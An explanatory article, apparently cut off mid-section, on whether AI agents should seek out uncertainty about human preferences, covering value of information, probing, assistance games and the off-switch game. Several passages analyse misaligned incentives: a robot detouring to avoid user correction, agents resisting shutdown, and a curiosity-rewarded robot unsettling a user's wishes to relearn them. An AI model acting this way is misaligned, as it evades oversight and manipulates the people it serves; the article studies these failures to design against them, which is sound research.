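# Should an Agent Deliberately Seek Out Situations Where It Is Unsure What Humans Want?

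## The question and the choices an agent has

An agent is a system that chooses actions on someone's behalf, such as a robot, a program, or a language model that can operate software tools. It usually has incomplete information about what that person wants. This is preference uncertainty, which differs from uncertainty about facts such as traffic or opening hours. The agent's designer has to decide how much extra effort the agent should make to learn what the person wants.

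The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano gave the example of a robot that has to deliver a parcel from a store, on a page of Arbital, a website of explanatory articles. Based on its observations of the user so far, the robot assigns a 60% chance that the parcel should go to the user's home and a 40% chance that it should go to the office. Delivery to the right address is worth 1, delivery to the wrong one is worth 0, and nothing else matters. The page is undated, but Christiano cited it in the discussion under Stuart_Armstrong's September 2016 post, *(C)IRL is not solely a learning process*.

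### Guess, ask, probe or hold back

The robot can act on its best guess and drive to the house without taking any of the user's attention. If its probabilities are accurate, it will be right six times in ten.

It can ask. "Home or office?" would probably settle the matter, at the price of an interruption.

An agent can probe, which means entering or creating an unclear situation to learn from how people respond. In Christiano's example, one route to the house passes the restaurant where the user is eating lunch. The robot could take that route with the parcel in plain view and see whether the user calls out. Silence would be weak evidence, since the user may not have looked up. More boldly, the robot could leave the parcel at the house and wait for a complaint.

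The agent can also act conservatively, choosing only actions that are acceptable under every plausible reading of what the person wants, or doing nothing. Neither address is acceptable under every reading, so the agent leaves the parcel in the store. Under the scoring above, an undelivered parcel earns 0, the same as a wrong delivery, so holding back can never beat a guess. Holding back can make sense when a wrong delivery is worse than none, for example because the parcel contains a surprise present for someone at the house.

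Most of these choices predate today's agents. *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (Horvitz, 1999) describes LookOut, a program that read a user's incoming email and estimated the probability that the user wanted to schedule something. Depending on that probability and on the benefits and drawbacks of acting, LookOut waited, asked the user, or opened the calendar. Horvitz counted bothering people needlessly as a drawback. He also recommended "doing less" but doing it correctly. For example, when LookOut could not work out the day and hour of a meeting, it displayed the whole week. This is a mild form of acting conservatively, because the week view helps whichever day the user had in mind. Horvitz does not list probing as an option.

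An agent can also combine these choices. *Designing for Doubt* (2026) proposes a pause that blocks the agent's next step without ending the task. The pause then leads to a question, a limited check, or a handoff to someone else, depending on what was missing.

An agent should settle some doubts by looking up the facts instead of asking the user. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Clarify the User or Verify the World?*, give the example of an airline customer who wants a later flight. Only the customer knows what "later" means, but the ticket number is in the airline's records, so asking for it wastes the customer's time. Their method has the agent list several interpretations of the customer's goal and predict its next step under each. If the interpretations lead to different steps, the agent asks the customer. If the next step is unclear even when the goal is held fixed, the agent looks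 up what it needs. Likewise, the delivery robot should check for itself whether the office accepts parcels on a Saturday.

### Three readings of "seek out uncertainty"

The mildest reading of the question concerns a decision the agent already faces. The robot is standing in the store with the parcel and tries to resolve a doubt before moving. The usual measure here is the value of information, which is the expected improvement in a decision from learning something before deciding.

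On a stronger reading, the agent enters new unclear situations to learn for later. The robot might accept unusual jobs because they are unusual, or ask where frozen food should go when nobody is home, even though none is waiting. In *Asking Smarter Questions*, Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026) work on a version of this for robots that learn from human teachers. People attend to only a few aspects of a task while teaching it, so the robot works out which aspects their teaching left unclear and asks about those. It includes an explanation with each question so that the person knows what to attend to when answering.

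The strongest reading of the question treats uncertainty, or reducing it, as good in itself. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) distinguishes two precisely defined agents of this kind: entropy-seeking agents, which pursue observations they cannot predict, and information-seeking agents, which pursue the largest expected change in their own beliefs. Suppose the parcel robot's user picks home or office each morning by tossing a coin. An entropy-seeking robot would keep asking every day forever, while an information-seeking one would stop once it had learned that a coin decides. Neither robot's objective depends on whether the parcel arrives. Human curiosity may be closer to the information-seeking kind. *Causality in the human niche* (2025) describes a view in cognitive science that people are drawn less to uncertainty than to how fast it shrinks.

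Some systems only appear to seek out situations where they are unsure what humans want. Wan, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Personalized Multi-Turn Dialogue with Curiosity Reward*, gave a language model a bonus for improving its estimate of what kind of user it was talking to. In the version that their theory covers, the bonus is the change in a score assigned to the model's beliefs, with later scores discounted. Over a long conversation, these changes cancel out, except for a starting amount that the model cannot influence. In theory, then, the bonus does not change which behavior is best and only helps training find that behavior sooner.

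Each reading needs different evidence. A calculation about one delivery can show whether today's question is worth asking, but not whether the robot should go looking for odd cases, because that depends on which deliveries come later and on what goes wrong during the search. Whether uncertainty has value of its own is partly a dispute about what people want agents for, which no experiment can decide alone.

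### Reward functions and how a system learns them

A reward function is a rule that scores each outcome with a number for how good it is for the person. Writing one down is harder than it sounds. Robohub's *Learning preferences by looking at the world* imagines a robot waiter that earns 1 for every dish it serves, with extra reward for speed. This rule leaves out the furniture and the wine bottles, so the robot has no reason to keep the furniture clean or steer around the bottles as it hurries.

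One response is for the delivery robot to consider two candidate reward functions instead of treating any single rule as the truth. One gives a reward of 1 for the house and has probability 0.6, and the other gives a reward of 1 for the office and has probability 0.4. The robot then scores each action by its average reward, weighted by these probabilities. Driving to the house scores 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.6, and driving to the office scores 0.4.

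This differs from picking the likelier function and forgetting the other, as Christiano's example on Arbital shows. Suppose the robot adopts the home rule but would switch rules if the user corrected it. After a correction, it might deliver the parcel to the office, which scores 0 under the home rule. A robot that foresees this will take a wasteful detour to avoid the restaurant. If the robot instead treats the true reward function as a fixed fact that it does not yet know, the user's correction is useful evidence about that fact, and the robot no longer has this reason to take the detour.

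Evidence of this kind comes from what people do. Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, showed that many sorts of feedback fit one pattern: the person picks an option from some set, and tends to pick options with higher reward. In the simplest case, the probability that a person whose reward function is r picks option c is

P(c | r) = exp(β · r(c)) / Σ exp(β · r(c′)),

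where the sum runs over all the options. The number β stands for how reliably the person picks the better one. At β = 0 the choice is random, and as β grows mistakes become rare. The system then updates its probabilities by Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising beliefs on new evidence.

Suppose the user sees both addresses and picks the office. With β = 1, a person who wants the office picks it 73% of the time, and a person who wants the house picks the office by mistake 27% of the time. The robot's probability for the office therefore rises from 40% to about 64%. With β = 3, the same answer raises it to 93%. How much the robot learns depends heavily on how reliable it assumes the person is.

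The sources of evidence differ mainly in the set of options:

- In a demonstration, the person performs the task, and the options are all the ways they could have performed it. Learning a reward function from this is inverse reinforcement learning. It normally assumes that the person acts close to optimally, and Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026), in *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*, point out how badly that fits someone who is still learning. A newcomer who takes a roundabout way to the office may simply not know the short one.
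- In a comparison, the person sees two courses of action and picks the better.
- An answer in words stands for all the courses of action that fit it. "Do not go over the water" leaves many routes open and excludes others.
- Even switching a robot off counts, because the person could have let it carry on and chose not to.

The same model is still used, for instance in *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* (2026). But each piece of feedback leaves something out. Jeon and colleagues describe a robot crossing a room with a rug in it. If a person compares two paths that both end at the goal, one over the rug and one around it, the robot learns about the rug but nothing about the goal.

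### When the person has no settled wish

So far the user has had an answer that the robot lacked, but this is only one possibility. *How Systems Treat Intent* (Ram, Kumaran and colleagues, 2026) separates three reasons why a request may leave a detail open. The user may have a definite answer and not have said it. The user may not need to settle the detail, because any reasonable choice will do. Or the user may have no answer yet but would not accept just anything, and forms a view after seeing the alternatives. For example, someone who has never thought about where the parcel should go may develop firm opinions on hearing that the office closes at three.

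A direct question works well when a user has a wish they haven't stated, but it can fail badly when they haven't yet formed one. In an example from *DiscoverLLM* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026), a user asks for a personal essay about a hard lesson, finds the draft wrong, and suggests a unique tone. The assistant asks what kind of unique tone, and the user does not know. One draft turns out too intimate and the next too distant. After several more turns, the user realizes they want an essay that is emotionally restrained but still revealing. Kim and colleagues treat this as discovery, in which the user already leans a certain way. They grant that some users may construct the wish entirely in the conversation, which gives the assistant more influence over it. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) extends this worry to any system that helps to form preferences, since such a system also helps to produce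 the signals it learns from.

Some people still cannot rank the options after thinking them over. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) argues that a reward function cannot express this because it puts everything on one scale. It must score one option higher or score both the same. If the scores are the same, a tiny improvement to either option, such as slightly cheaper delivery, should settle the choice, but it often doesn't for someone torn between two very different goods. For such a person, the robot's 60% and 40% are probabilities over two reward functions that are both wrong.

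### Blind spots, and the risk of looking for them

An agent that never looks for gaps in its understanding of what humans want tends not to find them. Suppose the robot always delivers to the house, and the user, too polite to complain, carries each parcel on to the office. Because the robot never tries delivering to the office, it gets no evidence that the house is the wrong choice. *AIXIjs* (2017) describes the extreme case, in which an agent's starting beliefs are so skewed that its own actions never lead it to correct them, although a learner that passively received enough data would recover.

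An agent that acts to find out what people want may cause harm while it learns. Roboticists call this problem safe exploration, and Niekum, in *Scaling Probabilistically Safe Learning to Robotics*, gives the example of a walking robot that tries new gaits without falling over. A parcel left on the wrong doorstep is easy to retrieve. But if it holds medicine that spoils in the heat, nobody would have approved leaving it there to see whether anyone objects, and the harm may be irreversible.

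Taylor, Yudkowsky and colleagues, in *Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, discuss ways to separate finding unclear cases from acting in them. They retell a parable about a neural network that the US army built to tell Soviet tanks from American ones. All the Soviet tanks had been photographed on sunny days and all the American tanks on cloudy ones, so the network learned to detect brightness. An active learner, a system that chooses its own questions, could generate a picture of an American tank in sunshine and ask a person to label it, which would expose the error before the system met any real tank. A more cautious design classifies a picture only when all its remaining hypotheses agree, and otherwise refers it to a person. This design deals with unclear cases only when they turn up, while the active learner creates them in order to ask about them. Both need a person with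 time to answer, and both need the right hypothesis to be among those the system can consider, so a network that couldn't represent weather wouldn't ask about sunshine.

### What each kind of evidence can show

| Kind of evidence | What it can show | What it cannot show |
|---|---|---|
| Decision theory and game theory | Which choice is best, given stated probabilities, rewards and costs | Whether real people and agents fit those assumptions |
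| Theorems on irreversible mistakes | What an agent of a defined type can or cannot guarantee | How often the defining conditions hold in practice |
| Simulation experiments | How a method performs when the experimenters know the true reward function | How it copes with wishes that nobody wrote down beforehand |
| Studies with people | Which questions people can answer, and what answering costs them | What happens over longer use or at higher stakes than the study had |
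| Tests and training of language models | Whether a given model asks when a request leaves something out, and whether training changes that | Whether people outside the test would have welcomed the question |
| Observation of agents in use | What agents and their users actually do | What would have happened if the agent had asked more, or less |

Tests of language models also need caution because many use a simulated user, a program (usually another language model) that plays the person. This makes experiments cheap and repeatable. *Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026) compared simulated users with participants in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria, and *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) compared 31 simulators with 451 people on the same tasks. The second paper sensibly concludes that success with a simulator shows that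 the agent can handle that simulator, and that any claim about people needs a separate test with people.

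## Decision theory: when learning what a person wants is worth its cost

The delivery robot is still in the store and assigns a 60% probability to the user's home and 40% to the office. If a correct delivery is worth 1 and a wrong one 0, driving straight to the home is worth 0.6 on average. If the robot asks first and the user answers correctly, the parcel reaches the right address, so asking is worth 1 minus the cost of the interruption. The information is therefore worth 0.4 before that cost. The robot should ask if the cost is below 0.4, and otherwise drive to the home.

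The same comparison works for any decision, and an old theorem supports it. In 1967 the statistician I. J. Good published a proof that free information never lowers expected utility, which is the average value of a choice's possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. Pettigrew (2024), in *The value of information and the epistemology of inquiry*, notes that Janina Hosiasson had already proved the result in 1931. Skyrms, in *The Value of Knowledge*, reports a version in two unpublished manuscript pages that Frank Ramsey wrote in the 1920s. The engineer Ronald Howard used the calculation in 1966 to put a price on information, and some methods for getting language models to ask better questions now build on it.

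### Why free information cannot hurt on average

The proof needs three ingredients: the reward functions i that the person might have, the actions j open to the agent, and the answers k that the person might give. Write U(j, i) for the value of action j when i is the true reward function. The contribution of answer k to the average value of action j is

g(k, j) = Σᵢ P(k | i) · P(i) · U(j, i).

An agent that acts now adds up these contributions for each action and takes the action with the largest total. An agent that asks first takes the best action for each answer and then adds up:

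- acting now: maxⱼ Σₖ g(k, j)
- asking first: Σₖ maxⱼ g(k, j)

The two calculations differ only in whether the agent adds across the possible answers before or after choosing an action. Asking first can never give a lower expected value, because the agent could always ignore the answer and do what it would have done anyway. For the robot, the answer "home" contributes 0.6 to driving to the house and nothing to driving to the office, while the answer "office" contributes 0.4 to driving to the office and nothing to driving to the house. If the robot must choose one destination before hearing the answer, the best it can get is 0.6, by driving to the house. If it asks first, it can choose the right destination for each answer, which gives 0.6 + 0.4 = 1.

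Pettigrew also states that for the gain to be more than zero, the agent must give some probability to an answer that would make its original choice no longer the best one.

This condition matters when people answer unreliably. Suppose the user names the right address with probability p, whichever address that is. If p is above 0.6, the robot should follow the answer, and the question is worth p − 0.6 before subtracting the cost of asking. In the model of human choice from the previous section, a reliability setting of β = 1 gives p = 0.73, so the question is worth 0.13. With β = 3, it is worth 0.35. If p is between 0.5 and 0.6, the question is worth nothing, because the robot would drive to the house even after hearing "office".

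The theorem is about averages, so a true answer can still lead to a worse result on a particular day. In an example of Pettigrew's, someone thinks sun, wind and rain are equally likely. Staying indoors is worth 8. Going out is worth 14 in sun, 6 in wind and 1 in rain, which averages 7, so they plan to stay in. Then they learn that it isn't raining. Going out now averages 10, so they go, but the day is windy and they get 6 instead of 8. Finding out was still the right choice, because someone who always learns whether it is raining before choosing averages about 9.3, compared with 8 for someone who always stays in.

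### When a probe pays for itself

So far the robot has had one parcel and been unsure about one thing. An agent that enters unclear situations to learn for later doesn't yet know which decisions it will use that learning for. Pettigrew shows that the theorem still holds in this case, as long as the agent also takes into account which decision has come up before it chooses.

The costs of looking are another matter, and a made-up case illustrates them. Suppose the user wants every parcel at the same address, T more deliveries are coming, and the robot will not find out the address unless it tries something. Knowing the address is worth 0.4 per delivery, or 0.4T in all. The robot can probe, for example by leaving a parcel at the office and watching what happens. This costs k in effort and annoyance, and with probability q it causes an irreversible loss L. If the probe is sure to reveal the address,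 it pays only if

0.4T > k + qL.

With k = 0.5, q = 1% and L = 100, the right-hand side is 1.5, and four later deliveries are enough. If q rises to 5%, the robot needs 14 deliveries. If q stays at 1% but the possible loss is 1,000, it needs 27.

Even if the probe passes this test, asking the user may be better when the robot can do so. If a question costing c would produce the same answer, the probe is better only if k + qL is less than c. In the mildest of the three cases, the question would have to cost more than 1.5, which is more than a correct delivery is worth. Probing therefore makes most sense when a question would not work, for example because the user has never thought about the matter and would only know what they want on seeing the parcel in the wrong place.

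The hardest numbers to estimate are q and L. A robot that is unsure what the user values is also unsure what the user would count as a loss, and any kind of harm it has overlooked counts as zero in the sum. T is uncertain too. If the user changes jobs next month, what the robot learned about the office may no longer apply.

### Uncertainty with nothing left to learn

An agent's uncertainty about what people want has no effect of its own if the agent expects to learn nothing more, so being unsure is not enough to make it careful or curious.

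The reason is a line of algebra. The agent scores an action by taking its expected reward under each candidate reward function r and averaging with the probabilities P(r). It gets the same number if it first averages the reward functions into a single one, r̄, and then scores the action by that:

Σᵣ P(r) · E[r | action] = E[r̄ | action], where r̄ = Σᵣ P(r) · r.

So the robot that puts 60% probability on home and 40% on the office behaves exactly like one that is certain a home delivery is worth 0.6 and an office delivery 0.4. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) describes this equivalence as well known for Markov decision processes, the standard model of step-by-step decisions, but stresses that it depends on the agent being unable to learn more about its reward function. An off switch breaks that assumption, because a person's decision to press it gives the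 robot information about what the person wants. Under suitable conditions, the robot then has a reason, by the value-of-information theorem, to leave the switch working.

The averaging result implies that uncertainty alone is no reason for caution or curiosity. Suppose an action is equally likely to be worth +100 or −99.8 to the user, depending on what the user wants. Its average is 0.1, so an agent that can't learn more prefers it to an action that is certainly worth 0. The agent would still hold back if the possible loss were large enough to make the average negative. For example, if a wrong delivery were worth −2 instead of 0, driving to the house would average −0.2, and the robot would leave the parcel in the store. But a robot that was certain the trip was worth −0.2 would do the same, so being unsure adds nothing beyond its effect on the average.

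### Expected information gain, and how it fades

People expect an agent that is uncertain about its utility function to act conservatively until it knows more. On the Alignment Forum, a discussion site for AI safety research, Michael Cohen argues that this caution depends on expected information gain, meaning how much the agent expects its beliefs to change (michaelcohen, 2023, *Utility uncertainty vs. expected information gain*). An agent that expects to learn has some reason to wait, but one that doesn't will act on the average of the utility functions it considers possible, however uncertain it is.

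The usual measure of a change in belief is the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the new beliefs to the old ones:

information gain = Σᵣ P_new(r) · log₂ ( P_new(r) / P_old(r) ).

If the user answers "home", the robot's probability for home rises from 0.6 to 1, a gain of 0.74 bits. If the user gives the more surprising answer, "office", the gain is 1.32 bits. The expected gain, weighted by the probability of each answer, is 0.97 bits. The robot can calculate this beforehand without knowing which way its beliefs will move. As *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (2020) explains, an agent that could predict the direction would already have updated its beliefs.

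michaelcohen's objection is that the expected gain goes to zero "pretty fast" as the agent acts. This happens because there is only so much to learn. *A Strongly Asymptotically Optimal Agent in General Environments* (Cohen, Catt and Hutter, 2019) proves this for an agent that explores more often the more it expects to learn. The agent's initial uncertainty is finite, so the information it can gain is finite, and its probability of exploring falls to zero. The parcel robot has only 0.97 bits to learn on the question of home or office.

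An agent that no longer expects to learn anything may still not know what it needed to. If a robot always delivers to the house and the user never complains, it expects to learn nothing from the next delivery, even though it is only 60% confident of what the user wants. The agent designed by Cohen and colleagues avoids this because it keeps some chance of following the most informative plan of every length. It therefore ends up with little uncertainty about the result of any course of action, including those it rarely takes.

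Rohin Shah, another AI safety researcher, agreed in a comment under the post that uncertainty about the utility function matters only while there is something left to learn. He said he talks about uncertainty anyway because, in the code, a distribution over reward functions replaces a single known one. He also asked where "pretty fast" came from, since the theorem the post cited describes only the limit. michaelcohen replied that he believed the gains added up to a finite total, which would make them shrink faster than 1/t, where t counts the time steps. The 1/t claim requires the gains to fall steadily, because a finite total also allows rare bursts of learning very late.

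Cohen also suggested that the agent might need enough evidence to identify the best policy by the time it stops learning. Shah thought this was too strong, because a household robot need not find the optimal cleaning schedule as long as it cleans fairly regularly. This seems right for cleaning, where a second-best schedule does little harm, but it is less reassuring where a small misunderstanding can do a lot of damage.

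Shah mainly doubted that a designer could write down a set of utility functions sure to include the true one, or say how likely each observation is under each function. The designer has to assume that link between observations and utility functions, because the agent can't observe it. If both problems were solved, he wrote, maximizing expected utility would be fine, even though the agent would prevent people from shutting it down. Cohen was less pessimistic about the second problem but agreed that the agent must not be able to game the link. The robot's numbers all depend on such a link, so if it reads a shrug as consent, it will miscalculate both the value of information and the information gain.

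### A robot that pays to avoid the answer

A learning agent can also have a reason to avoid information. Christiano's robot, described in the previous section, takes a detour around the restaurant if it acts on the rule it thinks most likely, home, but would switch when corrected. A short calculation shows how long a detour it will accept.

Suppose the user is sure to notice the robot if it passes the restaurant, and to speak up if the address is wrong. If the robot scores routes by the home rule alone, the detour gets 1 minus the penalty for taking it, because nobody interferes. The route past the restaurant averages 0.6, because there is a 40% chance that the user redirects the parcel to the office. The robot will therefore accept a penalty of up to 0.4 to stay out of sight, even though the earlier calculation showed that it should accept a penalty of up to 0.4 to be seen.

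Two simple fixes don't solve the problem. If the robot ignores feedback, it delivers to the house even as the user protests, and it still takes the detour if the user might switch it off. If the robot assumes that its goal will never change, it stops dodging the user but has no reason to seek the user out. Christiano adds that it is easy to construct cases where such a robot goes in circles forever and achieves nothing.

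On his Arbital page he offers two repairs. In the first, the robot learns preferences about process as well as outcomes. If users are asked whether a robot should avoid them so that they can't correct it, they will predictably say no, and the robot can learn this the same way it learns where parcels go. What it learns is then closer to robust instructions than to the person's values, since the person has no deep interest in how the robot works. The robot may still weigh the value of information, because the user would want it to.

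The second repair gives the robot's goal a fixed, indirect definition: do whatever scores best under the reward function that all the evidence, including future evidence, would support. This makes precise the previous section's idea of a true reward function that is fixed but unknown. The definition must include future evidence, because one based only on past observations would produce the original robot again. Under this definition, the robot treats a question about what the user wants just like a question about traffic, and the value-of-information calculation applies unchanged.

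Christiano finds the second repair more intuitively attractive and fairly easy to build in simple settings. In general, though, the robot can't compute the probabilities it needs, and the definition raises hard questions about how to combine conflicting preferences. The first repair is less principled but suits agents with limited memory and approximate reasoning, and taking it seriously made him much more optimistic about controlling AI. The choice of repair also affects who decides how far the agent should go in seeking uncertainty. Under the second, the agent calculates the limit itself, subject to the weaknesses of q and L described above. Under the first, it may go only as far as people would approve, and most would happily let a robot ask about an address but forbid it to test their reactions with a parcel of medicine.

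### Learning a lot and learning something useful

Value of information and expected information gain can rank the same questions in opposite orders. Suppose the robot isn't going to wrap anything but could ask which of eight wrapping papers the user likes best, when each is equally likely to be the favorite. It would learn a good deal about the user's taste, but the answer would have no decision value because it wouldn't change what the robot does.

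Now suppose the parcel should go to the house, but nobody is home. The robot can hand it to a neighbor, which normally loses nothing, or wait, which loses 0.5. There is a 1% chance that the user has fallen out with the neighbor and would count the handover as a loss of 100. Without asking, the robot waits, because handing the parcel over loses 1 on average. A reliable answer would let it skip the wait 99 times in 100.

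| Question | Expected information gain | Value of information |
|---|---|---|
| Home or office? | 0.97 bits | 0.4 |
| Which of these eight wrapping papers do you like best? | 3 bits | 0 |
| Do you mind if your neighbor takes the parcel? | 0.08 bits | 0.495 |

An agent that looked for the largest information gain would ask about the wrapping paper first and the neighbor last, which is the wrong order for this user on this day.

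There is still a case for information gain, because a designer often can't foresee which decisions are coming. If the robot starts wrapping presents at Christmas, for example, asking about the paper will have been useful. *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* notes that exploring for information is among the only known methods for learning in fully general environments. Pettigrew also describes a second theorem, by Graham Oddie, which shows that free evidence never lowers the expected accuracy of one's beliefs, whether or not any decision depends on them. This gives someone who wants accurate beliefs for their own sake a reason to ask about the paper, though a person waiting for a parcel has much less reason to want the question asked.

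Rewarding an agent for information gain creates a worse problem than idle questions. Suppose the designer gives the robot a bonus for every bit it learns about the user. Once it knows the address, ordinary deliveries earn no bonus, so the robot has to find or create something new to learn. It could keep inventing choices for the user, or leave parcels in odd places because it can't predict how the user will react. If the user's wishes can change, it could also unsettle one it already knew, for example by dwelling on the drawbacks of home delivery, and collect the bonus again for learning the new one. The robot needs no ill will to do this, because the bonus rewards it. The finite supply of information offers little protection, because there are far more than 0.97 bits to learn about how a person might react to strange situations.

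A robot that cares only about the deliveries has no such incentive. If it unsettles the user, its own next decision gets worse, and going to the trouble of finding out again can at best restore what it had. This protection is lost if the designer rewards the robot separately for the value of information, because the robot could then swap the labels on two parcels and earn a bonus for sorting them out. The conversational bonus described in the previous section is safer in this respect because its gains and losses cancel out over a long conversation. Any bonus a model gained by making its user harder to read and then learning about them again would be offset by an earlier loss.

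### Where the theorem fails

An agent can gather too much information even when the information is free. Skyrms imagines a case in which more free information is always available and the agent can always put off its decision. An agent that always takes the information never acts. Real questions also take time that the agent could have spent on something else. In Pettigrew's treatment, the agent compares gathering evidence with everything else it might do, such as making a sandwich.

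The theorem also assumes that learning about something doesn't change it. Skyrms recalls an Abbott and Costello film in which Costello has to keep a match dry and checks it by lighting it, which uses it up. Probing runs this risk more than asking does. If a robot opens a user's letter to find out whether they mind others opening their mail, the letter stays opened even if they do. Asking can change the answer too, especially when the agent gains from a particular reply.

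The agent must also use the answer sensibly. Skyrms mentions a "compulsive loser" who updates correctly and then picks the worst option. A likelier failure for a machine is to take a vague answer at face value, as in an example from Pettigrew. A handkerchief is rose, teal or ochre, each equally likely. If you ask its color, you get a true but vague reply, which is "rose or teal" if it is rose or teal, and "teal or ochre" if it is ochre. You can then take a bet that wins 3 if the handkerchief is teal and loses 2 otherwise. Before asking, you would refuse the bet because it averages −1/3. If you take either reply literally, teal has a probability of one half and the bet appears to average +0.5. You therefore always take it, and lose 1/3 on average because you asked. Someone who knew the rule behind the replies would realize that "teal or ochre" means ochre, and would gain from asking. Shah's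 worry about linking observations to utility functions applies here, since people often give such answers and don't tell the agent the rule behind them.

Attitudes to risk are a further limit. Buchak (2010), in *Instrumental rationality, epistemic rationality, and evidence-gathering*, shows that an agent can reasonably decline to look for more evidence when the chance of being misled outweighs the likely benefit. For an agent that maximizes expected utility, free evidence never has that problem. For one that gives extra weight to bad outcomes, it can. Campbell-Moore and Salow (2019), in *Avoiding Risk and Avoiding Evidence*, set out the reasoning with a lottery of 100 tickets:

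| | Ticket 1 | Tickets 2–11 | Tickets 12–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe option | $1,000 | $1,000 | $1,000 |
| Risky option | $0 | $2,000 | $1,000 |

Their agent values each extra dollar equally, but it scores an option by starting from the worst outcome and adding each possible improvement multiplied by the square of its probability. The safe option scores 1,000. The risky one scores 0 + 0.99² × 1,000 + 0.10² × 1,000, or about 990, so the agent chooses the safe option. Suppose the agent could first learn, for free, whether its ticket is among the first eleven. If it is, the risky option scores (10/11)² × 2,000, or about 1,653, and the agent switches. If it isn't, the two options are the same. Looking first therefore amounts to choosing the risky option, which the agent currently likes less, so it would pay almost $10 to avoid being told. Campbell-Moore and Salow note that an agent loses nothing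 by looking if it can settle on a plan in advance and stick to it.

Making an agent risk-averse for safety can therefore also make it less willing to ask. Judging options by their worst case can have the same effect. Pettigrew discusses a rule that considers a range of probabilities and picks the option with the best worst-case average. An agent following this rule will sometimes accept a loss to avoid learning more. *Can free evidence be bad?* similarly concludes that Good's theorem does not hold for agents with imprecise beliefs or desires under the plausible existing rules for such agents.

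All of this assumes that the person already has a settled wish for the agent to learn. For people who are still working out what they want, *Learning the Value of Value Learning* (London and Mohseni, 2025) proves a companion theorem about refining one's own values. In the paper's example, an arborist and a baker find a rare orange and are ready to fight over it. On reflection, the arborist wants the seeds and the baker wants the rind, so they can divide the orange in a way that suits both. The theorem itself covers a single person who splits an option into finer versions and can then choose between them. Suppose a user values delivery to the office at 0.5, then realizes on reflection that this could mean the front desk or their own desk, one worth 0.2 and the other 0.8. Before reflecting, the user was accepting the average, and now they can choose the option worth 0.8. If reflection is free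 and might reveal such a difference, its expected value is strictly positive. If each round of reflection has a fixed cost and brings less than the one before, the person should stop when the next round would cost more than its expected gain.

London and Mohseni prove this for people refining their own values, so the result doesn't directly cover an agent that tries to refine a user's values for them. The theorem requires the value a user now places on an option to equal the average of the values they might place on it after reflection. If a robot always asks questions that steer the user toward the front desk, because that is the shorter walk, it can predict which way the user's valuation will shift, so the condition fails.

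## Assistance games and the off switch: when uncertainty makes an agent defer

A user who knows that the robot is trying to learn can do more than answer its questions, for example by showing it things it would not have thought to ask about. An assistance game models both the person and the agent. They share one reward function, but only the person knows it. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) gave the standard definition and showed why asking and teaching can arise in such a game without anyone programming them in.

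### One reward for two players

At the start, the true reward function is drawn at random from a set of candidates. The person sees which one was drawn, while the robot knows only how likely each candidate was. At every step, both players see the state of the world and each other's past actions, each chooses an action, and they receive the same reward. A solution is a pair of strategies, one for each player, with the highest expected total reward.

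The robot's aim is always reward for the person, and watching the person only helps it learn what that involves. A robot that watches someone make coffee every morning can infer that the person wants coffee, but it shouldn't start wanting coffee itself.

As before, asking is worthwhile whenever the benefit of the answer outweighs the burden of the question. The game also gives the user a reason to answer honestly, because a wrong delivery hurts the user as much as the robot. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also describe a robot that tries making coffee under a person's guidance, even if the first cups are undrinkable. This is a kind of probing, and it is a good strategy in the game whenever the later cups make up for the bad ones.

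A small example from the same paper shows why a person might teach the robot without being told to. The person makes two office supplies, in any mix of paperclips and staples. The robot watches and then makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. Say the person values a paperclip at 0.52 and a staple at 0.48, and the robot starts out thinking every split of the value between the two is equally likely. A person who ignored the robot would make two paperclips, worth 1.04. A robot that expected this would conclude only that the person likes paperclips at least slightly better. It would estimate a paperclip's value at 0.75 on average and make 90 of them, worth 46.8 to this person. If the person instead makes one of each, worth 1.00, the robot makes 50 of each, worth 50. The person gives up 0.04 on their own items and gains 3.2 on the robot's.

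The best pair of strategies depends on the players having coordinated perfectly before the person learns the reward function, which real users have not done with their software. The pair is also very hard to compute in all but small games.

### Three moves and an off switch

A robot that is certain of its goal has a reason to stop people from switching it off, because it can't achieve that goal while it is off. In *The Off-Switch Game*, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues used a one-decision assistance game to study when this reason disappears.

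The robot has one action in mind, which is worth U to the person. The person knows U, but the robot has only probabilities for its possible values. The robot has three options. It can act at once, which covers every way of bypassing the person, including disabling the switch. It can defer, which means proposing the action and waiting for the person to either allow it or switch the robot off. Or it can switch itself off, which is worth 0.

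| Robot's move | If the person chooses "off" | If the person chooses "go ahead" |
|---|---|---|
| Act at once | U | U |
| Propose and wait | 0 | U |
| Switch itself off | 0 | 0 |

Let π(U) be the probability that the person lets an action worth U go ahead, and let E stand for the average over the robot's beliefs. The incentive to defer is the value of deferring minus the value of the better alternative:

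Δ = E[π(U) · U] − max{E[U], 0}.

The paper's first theorem concerns a rational person, who lets the action go ahead exactly when U is at least 0. Then Δ is never negative, and it is positive whenever the robot thinks the action might be good and might be bad. The proof compares deferring with each alternative. A robot that defers to such a person gets all the good outcomes and none of the bad ones. Compared with acting at once, it gains the losses it avoids. Compared with switching itself off, it gains the benefits it keeps. The incentive is the smaller of these two amounts:

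Δ = min{ Pr(U < 0) · E[−U | U < 0], Pr(U > 0) · E[U | U > 0] }.

Neither amount can be negative. The argument closely resembles the value-of-information theorem, because the robot learns from the person's decision whether U is above or below zero.

For example, an action might be worth +10 with probability 0.7 and −20 with probability 0.3. Acting at once averages 7 − 6 = 1, and switching off gives 0. Deferring gives 0.7 × 10 = 7, because the person stops the action whenever it would do harm. The incentive to defer is therefore 7 − 1 = 6.

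All of this depends on the person's choice being connected to U. If the robot regarded the off switch as a random event unrelated to U, deferring would only add a chance of failure, so it would never beat the better of the other two moves.

### When the person makes mistakes

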